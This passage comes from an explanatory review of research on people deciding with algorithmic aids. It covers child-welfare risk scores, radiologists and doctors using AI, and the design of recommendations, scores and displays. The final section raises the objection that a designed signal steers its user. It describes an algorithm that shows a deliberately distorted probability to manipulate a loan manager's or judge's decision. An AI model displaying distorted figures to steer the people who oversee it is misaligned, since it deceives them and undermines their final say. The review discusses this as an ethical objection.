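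That leaves 20 children whom only the algorithm would have investigated. Suppose 8 of them had 12 hospital visits in total and the rest had none. If an investigation prevents one visit per child, investigating all 20 would prevent 8 visits, because the other children had none to prevent. The algorithm's best case is therefore 52 visits. If teams with the tool end up with 50, they have done better than the algorithm would have, even with every uncertain assumption made in its favor.

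Nobody knows how much an investigation helps, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. Teams with the tool did better than the algorithm's best case unless an investigation was assumed to reduce harm by at least a full standard deviation, about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. In that range, the results were similar. Grimon and Mills conclude that the arrangement achieved complementarity. The estimates suggest this, but the difference between the teams and the algorithm's best case was not statistically significant.

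The comparison also depends on the algorithm being a risk score that uses no information about the new allegation. A model that used the caller's account, or that predicted the benefit of a visit, might do better. To check how much improvement was possible, the researchers considered a hypothetical rule based on perfect advance knowledge of which children would come to the most harm. That rule did better than the teams if investigations were effective enough.

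A second calculation bears on whether an agency should require investigations above a certain score, as Allegheny County did by default. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams without the tool did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a mandatory rule would probably have helped them. But teams that could see the score had already found most of the children whom such a rule would have caught, and later harm among the children with a 20 whom they did not investigate was only 0.1 standard deviations above average.

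### Northampton County: more action at the highest scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomized trial, of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. The trial gave supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records to help them decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Children with the highest predicted risk got more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

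Both trials show that a score can help people who keep the final say, but it seems to have helped in different ways. Supervisors in Northampton acted more on the cases that the algorithm ranked highest. The Colorado teams used the score to think about something else, and their decisions did not move closer to the score. An agency that measured success by how often workers followed the score would have considered the Colorado trial a failure.

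The outcomes differ too. In Colorado, the number of new reports fell by only 5 percent, which could easily be chance, even though hospital visits for harm fell. Grimon and Mills think new reports are a poor measure because they depend on who is watching the family. Reports from the police, which are fairly reliable, fell by about 12 percent and those from school staff rose by about 8 percent, though neither change was significant. In Northampton, some of the decline in reports may have come from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the reported home. Taking a child from their parents unnecessarily is also a serious harm, so the fall in reports, though good news, does not establish that the extra placements were right.

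### When caseworkers explain a score away

Neither trial recorded exactly what people said when they saw a score, but *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, that covered 207 reports. Some of the teams had access to a score from 1 to 20, much like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial. Those teams were supposed to discuss the report first, then look at the score and take it into account.

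High scores changed the final decision only twice. In one case, a score of 16 prompted a worker to reconsider a child's unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led the team to alert colleagues who were already handling another report about the same child.

When the score matched the team's decision, workers accepted it, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned it. When it did not match, workers looked for faults in the algorithm instead of reconsidering their decision. They said it relied too much on history, gave too much weight to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or did not account for the circumstances. One worker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

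Many of these objections were reasonable. The algorithm did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been hurt or that a parent had recently stopped taking medication. But workers who look for errors only in scores they dislike will also find reasons to dismiss accurate ones. Some of the workers' theories were also guesses. They had three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the algorithm used.

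The workers found scores in the middle of the range particularly unhelpful, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number." The screen also showed the predicted rate of removal at every score, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a 20, but the workers never discussed these percentages. If the team had agreed on a threshold, they could have placed a 12 above or below it. The tool's design is as much a problem as how people used it, since workers can't tell from a rank between 1 and 20 when to act.

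Eiermann and colleagues also found no relationship between scores and decisions, and took this as further evidence that scores seldom changed workers' minds. But the Colorado trial found almost no relationship either, even though the tool there appears to have improved decisions. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the statistics because they show workers discussing the score and keeping their decision. However, the recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, and workers knew that researchers would watch them.

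### Small effects that faded

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a tool introduced in December 2021 in another large county, in the western United States. The county's software could display the tool's score in morning screening meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used this difference to estimate the tool's effect, with about 130,000 records of children in reports from 2020 to 2023. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more families to a less intrusive kind of assessment. Nothing changed for high-risk reports, and the effects weakened over time.

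This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although their reports had the same average score. The researchers could not tell which team had handled each report from before the tool was introduced, so they could not separate the tool's effect from the morning teams' existing habits. Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool that Grimon and Mills tested. She therefore has an interest in good results, which makes the modest findings here somewhat more believable.

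The fading matters because most trials are not designed to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with how people change as they get used to an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi split a tool's effect into an immediate effect, from first seeing its output, and a habituation effect, from seeing it repeatedly. If a tool adds 8 points of accuracy at first and habituation takes away 5, the lasting gain is 3, but a trial that ended after one afternoon might report 8. They also define a skilling effect, the change in how people perform without the tool once they are used to it, which is negative if they have lost skill.

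They also show that a trial can mislead if the same people decide some cases with the algorithm and others without it, because what people learn from using the algorithm may affect how they decide the other cases. The Colorado trial had this design. Grimon and Mills found no sign of learning, and harm fell by similar amounts in each of the first three quarters of the trial, but those estimates are imprecise. They found no effect in the last quarter, perhaps because they had too little time left to observe hospital visits.

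### Radiologists and a prediction they could not combine

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is the best evidence on why experts can fail to gain from an accurate prediction. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and some with both. They estimated the chance that a condition was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. A reading counted as accurate if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

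The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it ranked them correctly 85 percent of the time. A formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's own estimate did so 88 percent of the time. The radiologists' estimates therefore contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4 percent closer to the specialists' opinion. The AI's predictions did not significantly improve the estimates on average, although the radiologists took them into account and moved 18 percent closer to the AI's estimates. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but hurt when it was uncertain, and the two effects canceled out.

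Underweighting the AI, one of the two mistakes behind this, cannot make anyone worse off by itself, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough is still better informed than before. The other mistake, correlation neglect, can push radiologists in the wrong direction. Here it means overlooking that the AI's reading and their own come from the same image.

Suppose a condition affects 15 percent of patients. A radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance at 60 percent, and the AI then predicts 30 percent. This prediction is a reason to lower the estimate, because the AI's prediction is usually similar when an image leads a radiologist to estimate 60 percent. A radiologist who overlooks this similarity raises the estimate instead, because 30 percent is twice the usual rate and by itself looks like evidence for the condition.

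The researchers describe how the radiologists combined the two sources with the formula

log(new odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

Someone who combined them correctly would give both a weight of 1 and use a likelihood ratio that allowed for the overlap. The radiologists behaved as if b were 0.26 and d were 0.88, with a likelihood ratio that ignored the overlap. In the example, the radiologist's own odds are 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5, and the likelihood ratio that ignores the overlap is (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.15 / 0.85), or about 2.4. Raising the odds to the power 0.88 and the ratio to the power 0.26, then multiplying the results, gives new odds of about 1.8, or a 64 percent chance. The prediction has raised the radiologist's estimate from 60 to 64 percent, when it should have lowered it.

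These are averages, and 48 percent of the radiologists improved with the AI. Neither experience nor skill reliably predicted who would improve. Bonuses for accuracy made no difference. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should be decided by a radiologist alone or by the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

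The AI in this experiment was a research model from 2019, but a better model might not fix the problem, because the mistake is in how people combine their own reading of an image with the AI's reading of the same image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds the same tendency to underweight AI in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation in words instead of a probability. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), however, radiologists with AI support became more accurate and better at telling when they were right. The AI also became more accurate when it had the radiologists' input.

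Judging one's own accuracy well may matter more than expertise, because it helps people decide when to follow the AI. A later analysis of the chest X-ray data, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* describes a similar result from another experiment, in which the value of AI to people of equal ability depended on how well they judged that ability.

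### Doctors and language models

Language models raise the question in a new form, because a doctor can describe a whole case to one and argue with its answer. Later trials have tried to improve on the result of an early one, published in 2024. In that trial, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes it, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half used only conventional resources, and the other half also had GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

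The trial did not establish why the physicians failed to benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists explanations that the trial's researchers offered but had not tested: poor prompts, attachment to a first idea, and rejection of correct suggestions that contradicted it. A later study, *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, provides some evidence on the first explanation. It used chat logs from two randomized trials to sort physicians by how much of a case they had entered. Some pasted in everything, some pasted parts, some wrote a summary, and some asked short questions as if using a search engine. No approach was associated with higher scores. The physicians had chosen their own approach, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that the problem was not simply a lack of information in the prompt.

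Results were better for decisions about what to do after a diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarizes a trial with 92 physicians and five written cases, in which GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial that changed how 70 clinicians worked with a customized GPT. The clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. In one version of this process, the clinician saw the model's opinion before giving their own, and in the other they gave their own first.

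| Trial | Usual resources | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial of 2024 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (averages) | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (clinician first) | 90% |

Clinicians gained 7 to 10 points, far more than in the earlier trial. One plausible reason is that the software compared the two opinions and worked out what their disagreement meant, a step the radiologists had got wrong. But the trial compared this arrangement with clinicians' usual resources, not with an ordinary chatbot, so the gain could also have come from the model itself. The presentation of advice seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of a model's advice to physicians reading scans had a large effect overall, although two formats gave no significant gain.

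Doctors with the model did not do better than the model alone in either trial in the table. The gap of 5 to 8 points in the second trial was not significant, so the clinicians there may have matched the model. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so the model alone would probably score higher on such cases today.

These trials are weaker evidence for letting a model diagnose real patients than they seem. Before a case is written up, someone has already asked the right questions, examined the patient and left out what did not matter. The written case also gives the doctor and the model the same facts, whereas the best reason for keeping a doctor in charge is that the doctor may know something about the patient that the model doesn't. The trials do show that a doctor's reasoning about written facts is no longer a strong reason for an override.

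### What separates the successes from the failures

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Grimon and Mills summarize it as showing that the combination is more likely to help when people have more expertise in the task than the algorithm and know where their advantage lies. This fits both the trials with written cases, where the model was stronger and the doctors added nothing measurable to it, and Colorado, where workers knew that only they had the new allegation.

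Other trials fit less well. The table compares five studies on two features that could explain the Colorado result.

| Study | What only the people knew | Group decision | Effect of adding the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | The new allegation | Yes | Less harm |
| Eiermann and colleagues, Douglas County | The new allegation, parents' court records | Yes | High scores changed two decisions |
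| Haim and Vaithianathan, western county | The new allegation | Yes | Small changes that faded |
| Agarwal and colleagues, chest X-rays | Clinical history, in about half of the readings | No | No gain on average |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, written cases | Little or nothing | No | Higher accuracy |

Exclusive information is the only proposed explanation that a trial has tested directly. Because Agarwal and colleagues varied the clinical history and the AI's predictions separately, they could check whether the AI helped more when radiologists had information that it lacked. They found no detectable difference. The history helped radiologists about as much with the AI as without it. Grimon and Mills suggest that an agency might deliberately keep some data out of an algorithm so that workers stay alert and know what they can contribute. The county in their trial did this, but the trial did not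 include a version of the tool with fuller data for comparison, so the suggestion is a conjecture. Withholding data would also make the algorithm less accurate than it could be.

None of these trials varied how much people knew about the algorithm's inputs. The Colorado workers understood the inputs fairly well and did better than the Douglas County workers, some of whom were guessing what they were. But the radiologists read instructions explaining the algorithm, looked at 50 examples of its output, and had to answer questions correctly before starting. They knew that the AI used only the X-ray, yet they still treated its prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray. Knowing an algorithm's inputs may help people notice relevant information it left out without helping them account for the information its prediction already reflects.

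The idea that group discussion helped is also a conjecture. A colleague can challenge a weak reason for dismissing a score, and other research has found that groups make fairer and more accurate decisions than individuals. The Colorado teams varied in size from day to day, and some racial and social gaps narrowed more in the larger teams. But the reduction in harm did not clearly depend on team size, and the county had not assigned workers to teams at random. Discussion is not enough by itself, since the Douglas County workers also met in groups and used the conversation to agree on why the score was wrong.

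The trials suggest that decision aids may help more when experts spend longer on each case. In Colorado, the benefit was concentrated in reports that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. Radiologists spent less than 3 minutes on a patient. The Douglas County teams averaged 12 minutes per report and rarely changed their minds. GPT-4 helped physicians in the trial where they spent longer on each case with it than without it, but not in the trial where they spent slightly less. However, difficult cases take longer and also leave more room for help, so the Colorado result could reflect difficulty rather than time. None of the trials randomly gave some teams more time, which would be needed to find out whether time matters.

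## What a decision aid should show the person who decides

The radiologists in the last section gained nothing on average from an accurate prediction because they combined it badly with their own reading. The designer of a decision aid can try to prevent this by choosing how much of the prediction to show, in what form and in which cases. These choices can change decisions even if the prediction stays the same.

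In the notation used earlier, the designer chooses a rule s that turns the recorded facts X into a signal, s(X). The signal may be a score, a recommendation, a few highlighted facts or nothing at all. The person uses the signal and their private information U to make the decision D, with some noise ε. The designer wants the rule that leads to decisions with the lowest expected loss. If the person combined evidence correctly and had the same aims as the designer, the best rule would be to disclose the full prediction. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proves this for a model of loan approval. Real people make mistakes and may have other aims, so a less informative signal can lead to better decisions.

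### A correct recommendation that does harm

Suppose 100 defendants each have a calibrated risk of 0.35. A bad outcome does 1 unit of harm. Detention prevents it but does 0.4 units of harm, so the threshold for detention is a risk of 0.40. At the hearing, the judge learns enough to distinguish 20 defendants with a risk of 0.75 from 80 with a risk of 0.25. Without advice, the judge detains the 20.

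| What the judge does | Cost of detention | Expected harm | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice and detains 20 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Follows a recommendation to release everyone | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Follows a recommendation to detain everyone | 40 | 0 | 40 |

"Release" is the right recommendation for anyone who has only the score, since a loss of 35 is lower than one of 40. If the judge always follows it, though, the judge's loss rises from 28 to 35, because it changes only the 20 decisions the judge was getting right. Few judges comply every time, but each of those 20 people released on the tool's advice adds 0.35 to the loss.

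The same recommendation would help a judge without that insight. If the judge detained 20 of the 100 at random, the loss without advice would be 36 (8 for detention and 28 for harm), and following the recommendation would lower it to 35. A designer therefore can't tell from the tool's accuracy alone whether its recommendations will improve decisions.

### Recommendations that allow for the response

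Designers usually recommend whichever action looks best given the algorithm's data, as if the recommendation took effect by itself. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that they should look instead at the cases in which a recommendation changes the decision. For a recommendation to release, the gain is

n × (p_change × −1 + c),

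or more simply n × (c − p), where n is the number of defendants whom the judge would have detained but releases on the tool's advice, p is the average risk of those n defendants, and c is the cost of detention. In the example, this is 20 × (0.40 − 0.75) = −7, which is the rise from 28 to 35. The average risk of all 100 defendants does not enter the formula.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 invented applicants and earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. Only the participants saw which job each applicant wanted, and only the algorithm had the applicant's personality type, labeled A to E. Every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60 percent of those in sales and 40 percent in communications. Someone using only the job, or only the type, would be right 76 percent of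 the time at best.

Participants received one of four sets of recommendations or none at all.

| Recommendations | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Reject | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary | Reject | Hire | Hire | Reject | 81.6% |
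| Complementary triage | Reject | No advice | Hire | Reject | 80.1% |

The predictive version is the most accurate rule for an algorithm that decides alone. It recommends hiring type E applicants because at least half of them are good. But that share includes the engineers, whom participants mostly hired anyway, and fewer than half of the other type E applicants are good. The complementary version ignores the engineers and recommends rejecting type E applicants. That recommendation is wrong for the engineers, but participants usually overrode it for them and followed it when they were unsure.

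People with the complementary version did better than people alone or the best algorithm alone. They also departed from its recommendations in 26 percent of decisions, compared with 20 percent for people with the predictive version. As in the Colorado trial, how often people complied was a poor measure of whether the advice helped.

A perfectly rational participant would have done best with complementary triage, making one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants did about as well with the simpler complementary version as with complementary triage, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants' understanding of their algorithm also mattered. Of the 961 people who got recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their own algorithm incorrectly, and in that group the differences between versions were mostly not significant.

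The designer's task was easier in the game than it would be in a court, because the researchers knew exactly what participants knew and when it mattered, whereas a court does not know what its judges notice. For such cases, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning from people's mistakes. The designer collects decisions that people made without advice, groups them by the recorded facts, and checks whether reversing one kind of decision would have improved the results on average. The tool recommends the reversal if so, and otherwise recommends nothing. In the bail example, reversing the 20 detentions would add 0.35 to the loss per case and reversing the 80 releases would add 0.15, so the tool would make no recommendation and the loss would remain 28.

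This rule protects against the worst case if three assumptions hold. Recommendations must never lead people to do the opposite, people must be at least as likely to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise have been wrong as when they would have been right, and decisions made without a recommendation must not get worse once the tool is in use. The second assumption is doubtful for the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who were slightly less likely to adjust the worst estimates. If people are more likely to follow recommendations when they would otherwise have been right, the tool should make fewer of them.

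The rule also requires knowing what would have happened if the person had decided differently, which the selective labels problem usually prevents. An alternative is to assign several sets of recommendations at random and, for each kind of case, keep the set that leads to the best results. This works only if a person's response to one recommendation does not depend on the tool's other recommendations, but there is evidence that it does.

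### When withholding advice helps

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) studied an algorithm that gives advice only when it is likely to help. They recruited 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to estimate the risk that each of 50 defendants would violate the terms of their release. Participants gave their own estimate first. A second model, trained on 6,250 estimates by earlier participants, then predicted whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's. In the 37 percent of cases where it predicted this, the participant saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

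Noti and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect estimate scores 1. People scored 0.719 without advice, 0.755 with advice in randomly chosen cases, 0.770 with advice in every case, and 0.781 with selective advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. When the errors were not squared, people with selective advice did slightly better than the algorithm.

Selective advice reduced false alarms but increased missed violations. If an estimate above 30 percent counts as "high risk," false alarms fell from 38 percent of defendants who would not violate their terms under constant advice to 23 percent under selective advice, while misses rose from 42 to 51 percent of those who would. Among 100 defendants, a third of whom would violate their terms, that is about 10 fewer false alarms and 3 more misses. A court that considers a miss more than about three times as bad as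 a false alarm should prefer constant advice.

Participants also responded more to advice when it was rare. Those who got it every time moved an average of 32 percent of the way toward the algorithm's estimate, while those who got it in randomly chosen cases moved 77 percent. Within the second group, people who happened to get advice less often responded to it more. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, and suspect that people get used to constant advice and stop paying attention to it. A stronger response is useful only if the advice is good. In the worked example, a judge who rarely got advice from the tool might be more likely to release the 20.

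Constant advice also made people imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and participants who saw its estimate every time almost never did either. Participants without advice estimated zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. Participants who received selective advice continued to give estimates of zero.

The participants were laypeople reading short descriptions, with little information that the algorithm lacked, so the experiment is better evidence about how people take advice than about private information. A court would also have to make time for a first estimate in every case. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment with a consistent result, in which people did better when they learned that the algorithm had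 left a case to them but did not see its prediction.

### Highlighting a few facts

A decision aid can point to the few facts in a long file that matter most in this case instead of making a recommendation. Guo and Spiess (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* that the person can combine these facts with private information, and that each fact is true by construction, whereas a summary by a language model might contain errors.

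The effect of showing only some facts depends on what the reader infers from the facts left out. Suppose a tool can display three facts about a defendant but displays only an old missed court date. A "sophisticated" reader, in Guo and Spiess's terms, infers that the defendant probably has no recent violent conviction, because the tool would have displayed it. A "naive" reader considers only the missed date and assumes the defendant is as likely to have such a conviction as the average person who has missed court.

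A tool designed for sophisticated readers can fail badly with naive ones. An extreme example would display the defendant's age whenever the risk is high and the defendant's address whenever it is low. A reader who knew this rule could infer the risk, but a naive reader would learn only an age or an address. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. They prove that the loss from giving naive readers a tool designed for sophisticated ones has no upper limit, and that the best display rule for sophisticated readers can be practically impossible to compute.

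They illustrated this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It even did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price.

If a reader interprets all 43 facts correctly, no selection made from those facts alone can beat displaying all of them. The advantage in that last result must therefore come from errors in the reader's model or from an algorithm that already has the price and picks facts that lead the reader toward it. The setup suggests the second explanation, because the algorithm is given all 44 characteristics of a home, including its price. A bail tool has only a prediction of what a defendant will do, so it could steer a judge toward a wrong answer just as effectively. The simulation also had no human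 participants, and real readers are probably a mixture of the two types.

### Coarser scores

A designer can also show only the range a score falls in. Suppose a loan officer should approve anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, but gives the AI too little weight and approves only if it displays 65 percent or more. The officer wrongly refuses an applicant whose displayed score is 60 percent. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50 percent, the officer has to judge by the average applicant in that range, whose chance of repaying may be 75 percent, and approves.

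Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, who earned 10 cents for each correct decision on simplified versions of real applications. Some saw no AI score, some saw the exact probability, and others learned only whether the score was above a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70 percent. The 50 percent cutoff, which their theory favored, worked best. With it, people were 6 percentage points more accurate than with no score and 4 points more accurate than with the exact probability. They also decided about 7 percent faster than with the exact probability.

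The participants had no useful information beyond what the AI used, so the AI would have done better by deciding alone. When the person deciding has private information, the same display can make decisions worse. Telling the judge in the worked example that a score is below 0.40 amounts to recommending release, and could cause the same loss of 7 units. Showing the exact score of 0.35 would at least let the judge see that the case is close to the threshold and that a moderately strong fact could change the decision.

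Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found no benefit from coarser scores in an online experiment where people checked whether statements were true. They first measured V(x), the share of people who classify a statement correctly when the AI gives it a probability x of being true. For equal numbers of statements at 0.5 and 0.9, showing the exact probabilities gives an average accuracy of (V(0.5) + V(0.9)) / 2, while showing "0.7" for both gives V(0.7). If V is convex (curves upward), the exact probabilities are at least as accurate for every such pair. The measured V was convex, so they predicted that always showing the exact probabilities would be best when people had to make every decision.

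A second round of the experiment confirmed this, although a simple three-level display, like a traffic light, did about as well. The two studies differ in several ways, including that one used professionals and the other used laypeople. A plausible reason for the conflict is that the fact-checkers had something to add to the AI's prediction and the loan specialists did not. V also comes from people who saw exact probabilities, so the method assumes that they would respond to "0.7" the same way if they knew it was an average.

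### Sets of plausible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, as in diagnosis, a decision aid can show a short list instead of a single answer. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds such lists with a guarantee about how often they contain the correct answer. The method, conformal prediction, starts with past cases whose answers are known. The designer checks what probability the model gave the correct answer in each case and picks a cutoff that, say, 90 percent of those probabilities reach. For a new case, the list includes every answer whose probability reaches the cutoff. If new cases resemble the old ones, about 90 percent of lists will contain the correct answer.

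For example, a model might give four diseases probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.20, the doctor sees only the first two. A lower cutoff leaves out the true disease less often, but the longer list makes the choice harder. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) describes this trade-off as fully under the designer's control. Suppose longer lists include the true disease in 95 percent of cases and doctors pick it in 80 percent of those, while shorter lists include it in 85 percent of cases and doctors pick it in 92 percent of those. If doctors must choose from the list, their overall accuracy is 76 percent with the longer lists and 78 percent with the shorter ones, even though the shorter lists leave out the true disease three times as often.

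Straitouri and colleagues require experts to choose from the algorithm's list of answers, so that they don't have to work out when to trust it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) defends this restriction with a large experiment in which some people could also choose answers outside the list. In that group, people answered correctly when the list left out the right answer less often than they answered incorrectly when the list included it. This is weaker support than it seems, since some of the wrong answers may have come from the list, and the restriction would not prevent those.

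The restriction also takes away part of the person's final say, because they can no longer reject the algorithm's output. A doctor who has just learned that a patient came back from a region with malaria could not diagnose malaria if the model had left it off the list. The coverage guarantee does not rule this out, since it holds only on average over all cases and may fail for an unusual patient or a small group.

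People who may choose freely need to know how much confidence each answer deserves, which a list of possible answers does not show. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) contrasts such lists with calibrated probabilities, which a rational person can use directly. Lists also add little to a yes-or-no decision, because a list of one answer is a recommendation and a list of both is the same as withholding advice.

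### Stated uncertainty

A predicted risk of 0.35 expresses uncertainty about the outcome, but the figure is itself uncertain. Another model, just as accurate overall, might have given 0.25 or 0.45. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, used this kind of disagreement in a field experiment at a selective American university. They trained two models on slightly different years of admissions data to score applicants from 1 to 10. The models performed about equally well, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

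When the models disagreed about an applicant, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. But only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, and the margin of error allows an increase of up to about 1 point, which would mean about a quarter more admissions. The university's choice of model might therefore still matter to applicants.

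The experiment tested whether arbitrary differences in scores influence decisions. It did not test whether displaying uncertainty helps, because the admissions officers never saw that the models disagreed. It does suggest that such a display would have changed little there, since the officers barely responded to the score itself. They used it mainly to decide which files to read first, and they also had essays and recommendation letters to consider. Admissions decisions have no correct answer, so we can't check whether the officers were right to discount the scores.

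In principle, a range is most useful to someone who has information beyond the score. A judge who has only the score should make the same decision whether the risk is certain to be 0.35 or equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.45, because the expected loss is the same. For a judge who can ask questions, a wide range is a reason to keep asking, because further facts might settle which figure is closer. However, Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an AI's displayed confidence changed people's judgments, so a badly calibrated range could mislead them as much as a bad score.

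### Reminders of what the algorithm has not seen

The simplest addition to a score is a note about the facts it leaves out. In the worked example, the screen might display a note that the score does not reflect anything that emerged at the hearing. If the note leads the judge to keep detaining the 20, the loss stays at 28. But it may also encourage the judge to act on weak impressions of the other 80. Each needless detention among the 80 adds 0.15 to the loss, so the note does more good than harm as long as it causes fewer than 47 such detentions.

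In their hiring game, McLaughlin and Spiess put a note like this on the screen to remind participants that they knew the job and the algorithm did not. Participants mostly overrode bad recommendations about engineers, but the researchers did not compare screens with and without the note, and participants also had a chart showing that every engineer was good. A judge has no such chart and needs to know which of the facts missing from the score are predictive. A reminder that "the score does not include whether the defendant has a phone" would be harmful if judges already give that fact too much weight, as the less skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city did.

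Reminders of missing facts also don't prevent double counting. A hotline worker needs to know that the score leaves out today's call but already includes the two earlier reports. The radiologists' double counting suggests that even knowing this may not be enough. The software could instead do part of the arithmetic by letting a worker enter a new fact, such as a violent former partner moving back in, and showing how much it changed the risk in similar past cases. This would not help with facts as rare as a broken leg.

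### Better decisions now or a better decision-maker later

Tailoring a display to people's current mistakes can leave those mistakes in place. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a doctor who relies on an algorithm to choose which tests to run. A test's weight is how strongly its result should move the doctor's estimate of the patient's risk. The true weights of three tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15.

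Leaving out a test adds the square of its true weight to the doctor's expected error, while including it adds the square of the difference between that weight and the one the doctor gives it. The first test is the most informative, but including it adds (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25, while leaving it out adds only 0.3² = 0.09. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore choose the second and third tests, for a total error of 0.0925. Including all three would give 0.2525.

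Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after that. With only the second and third tests, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns to read the best test. From the third patient on, the total error is lower with all three tests. Noti and colleagues prove that the designer can pick one set of tests and keep to it, and that the best set becomes more informative the more the designer cares about later patients and the faster the doctor learns.

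The early patients get worse care while the doctor learns, which is hard to justify in an emergency. A hospital could avoid some of this harm by teaching with past cases. The model also assumes that practice eventually makes the doctor's beliefs accurate, which requires finding out what happened to patients. Judges rarely get such feedback. If the algorithm's output is the only feedback people get, they may learn to agree with it rather than to predict accurately. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants' first estimates moved closer to the algorithm's but became only slightly better at predicting what the defendants did.

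### The objection from manipulation

A designer who chooses a signal for its effect on decisions is steering the person who is supposed to be in charge. In one of Xu and Dean's examples, a loan manager reads high probabilities as lower than they are, and so treats a true repayment chance of 0.80 as if it were 0.67. An algorithm that has learned this habit can display 0.94 to make the manager decide as if the chance were 0.80. In another example, a judge is more lenient toward women, so the algorithm displays 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man to get the same decision for both.

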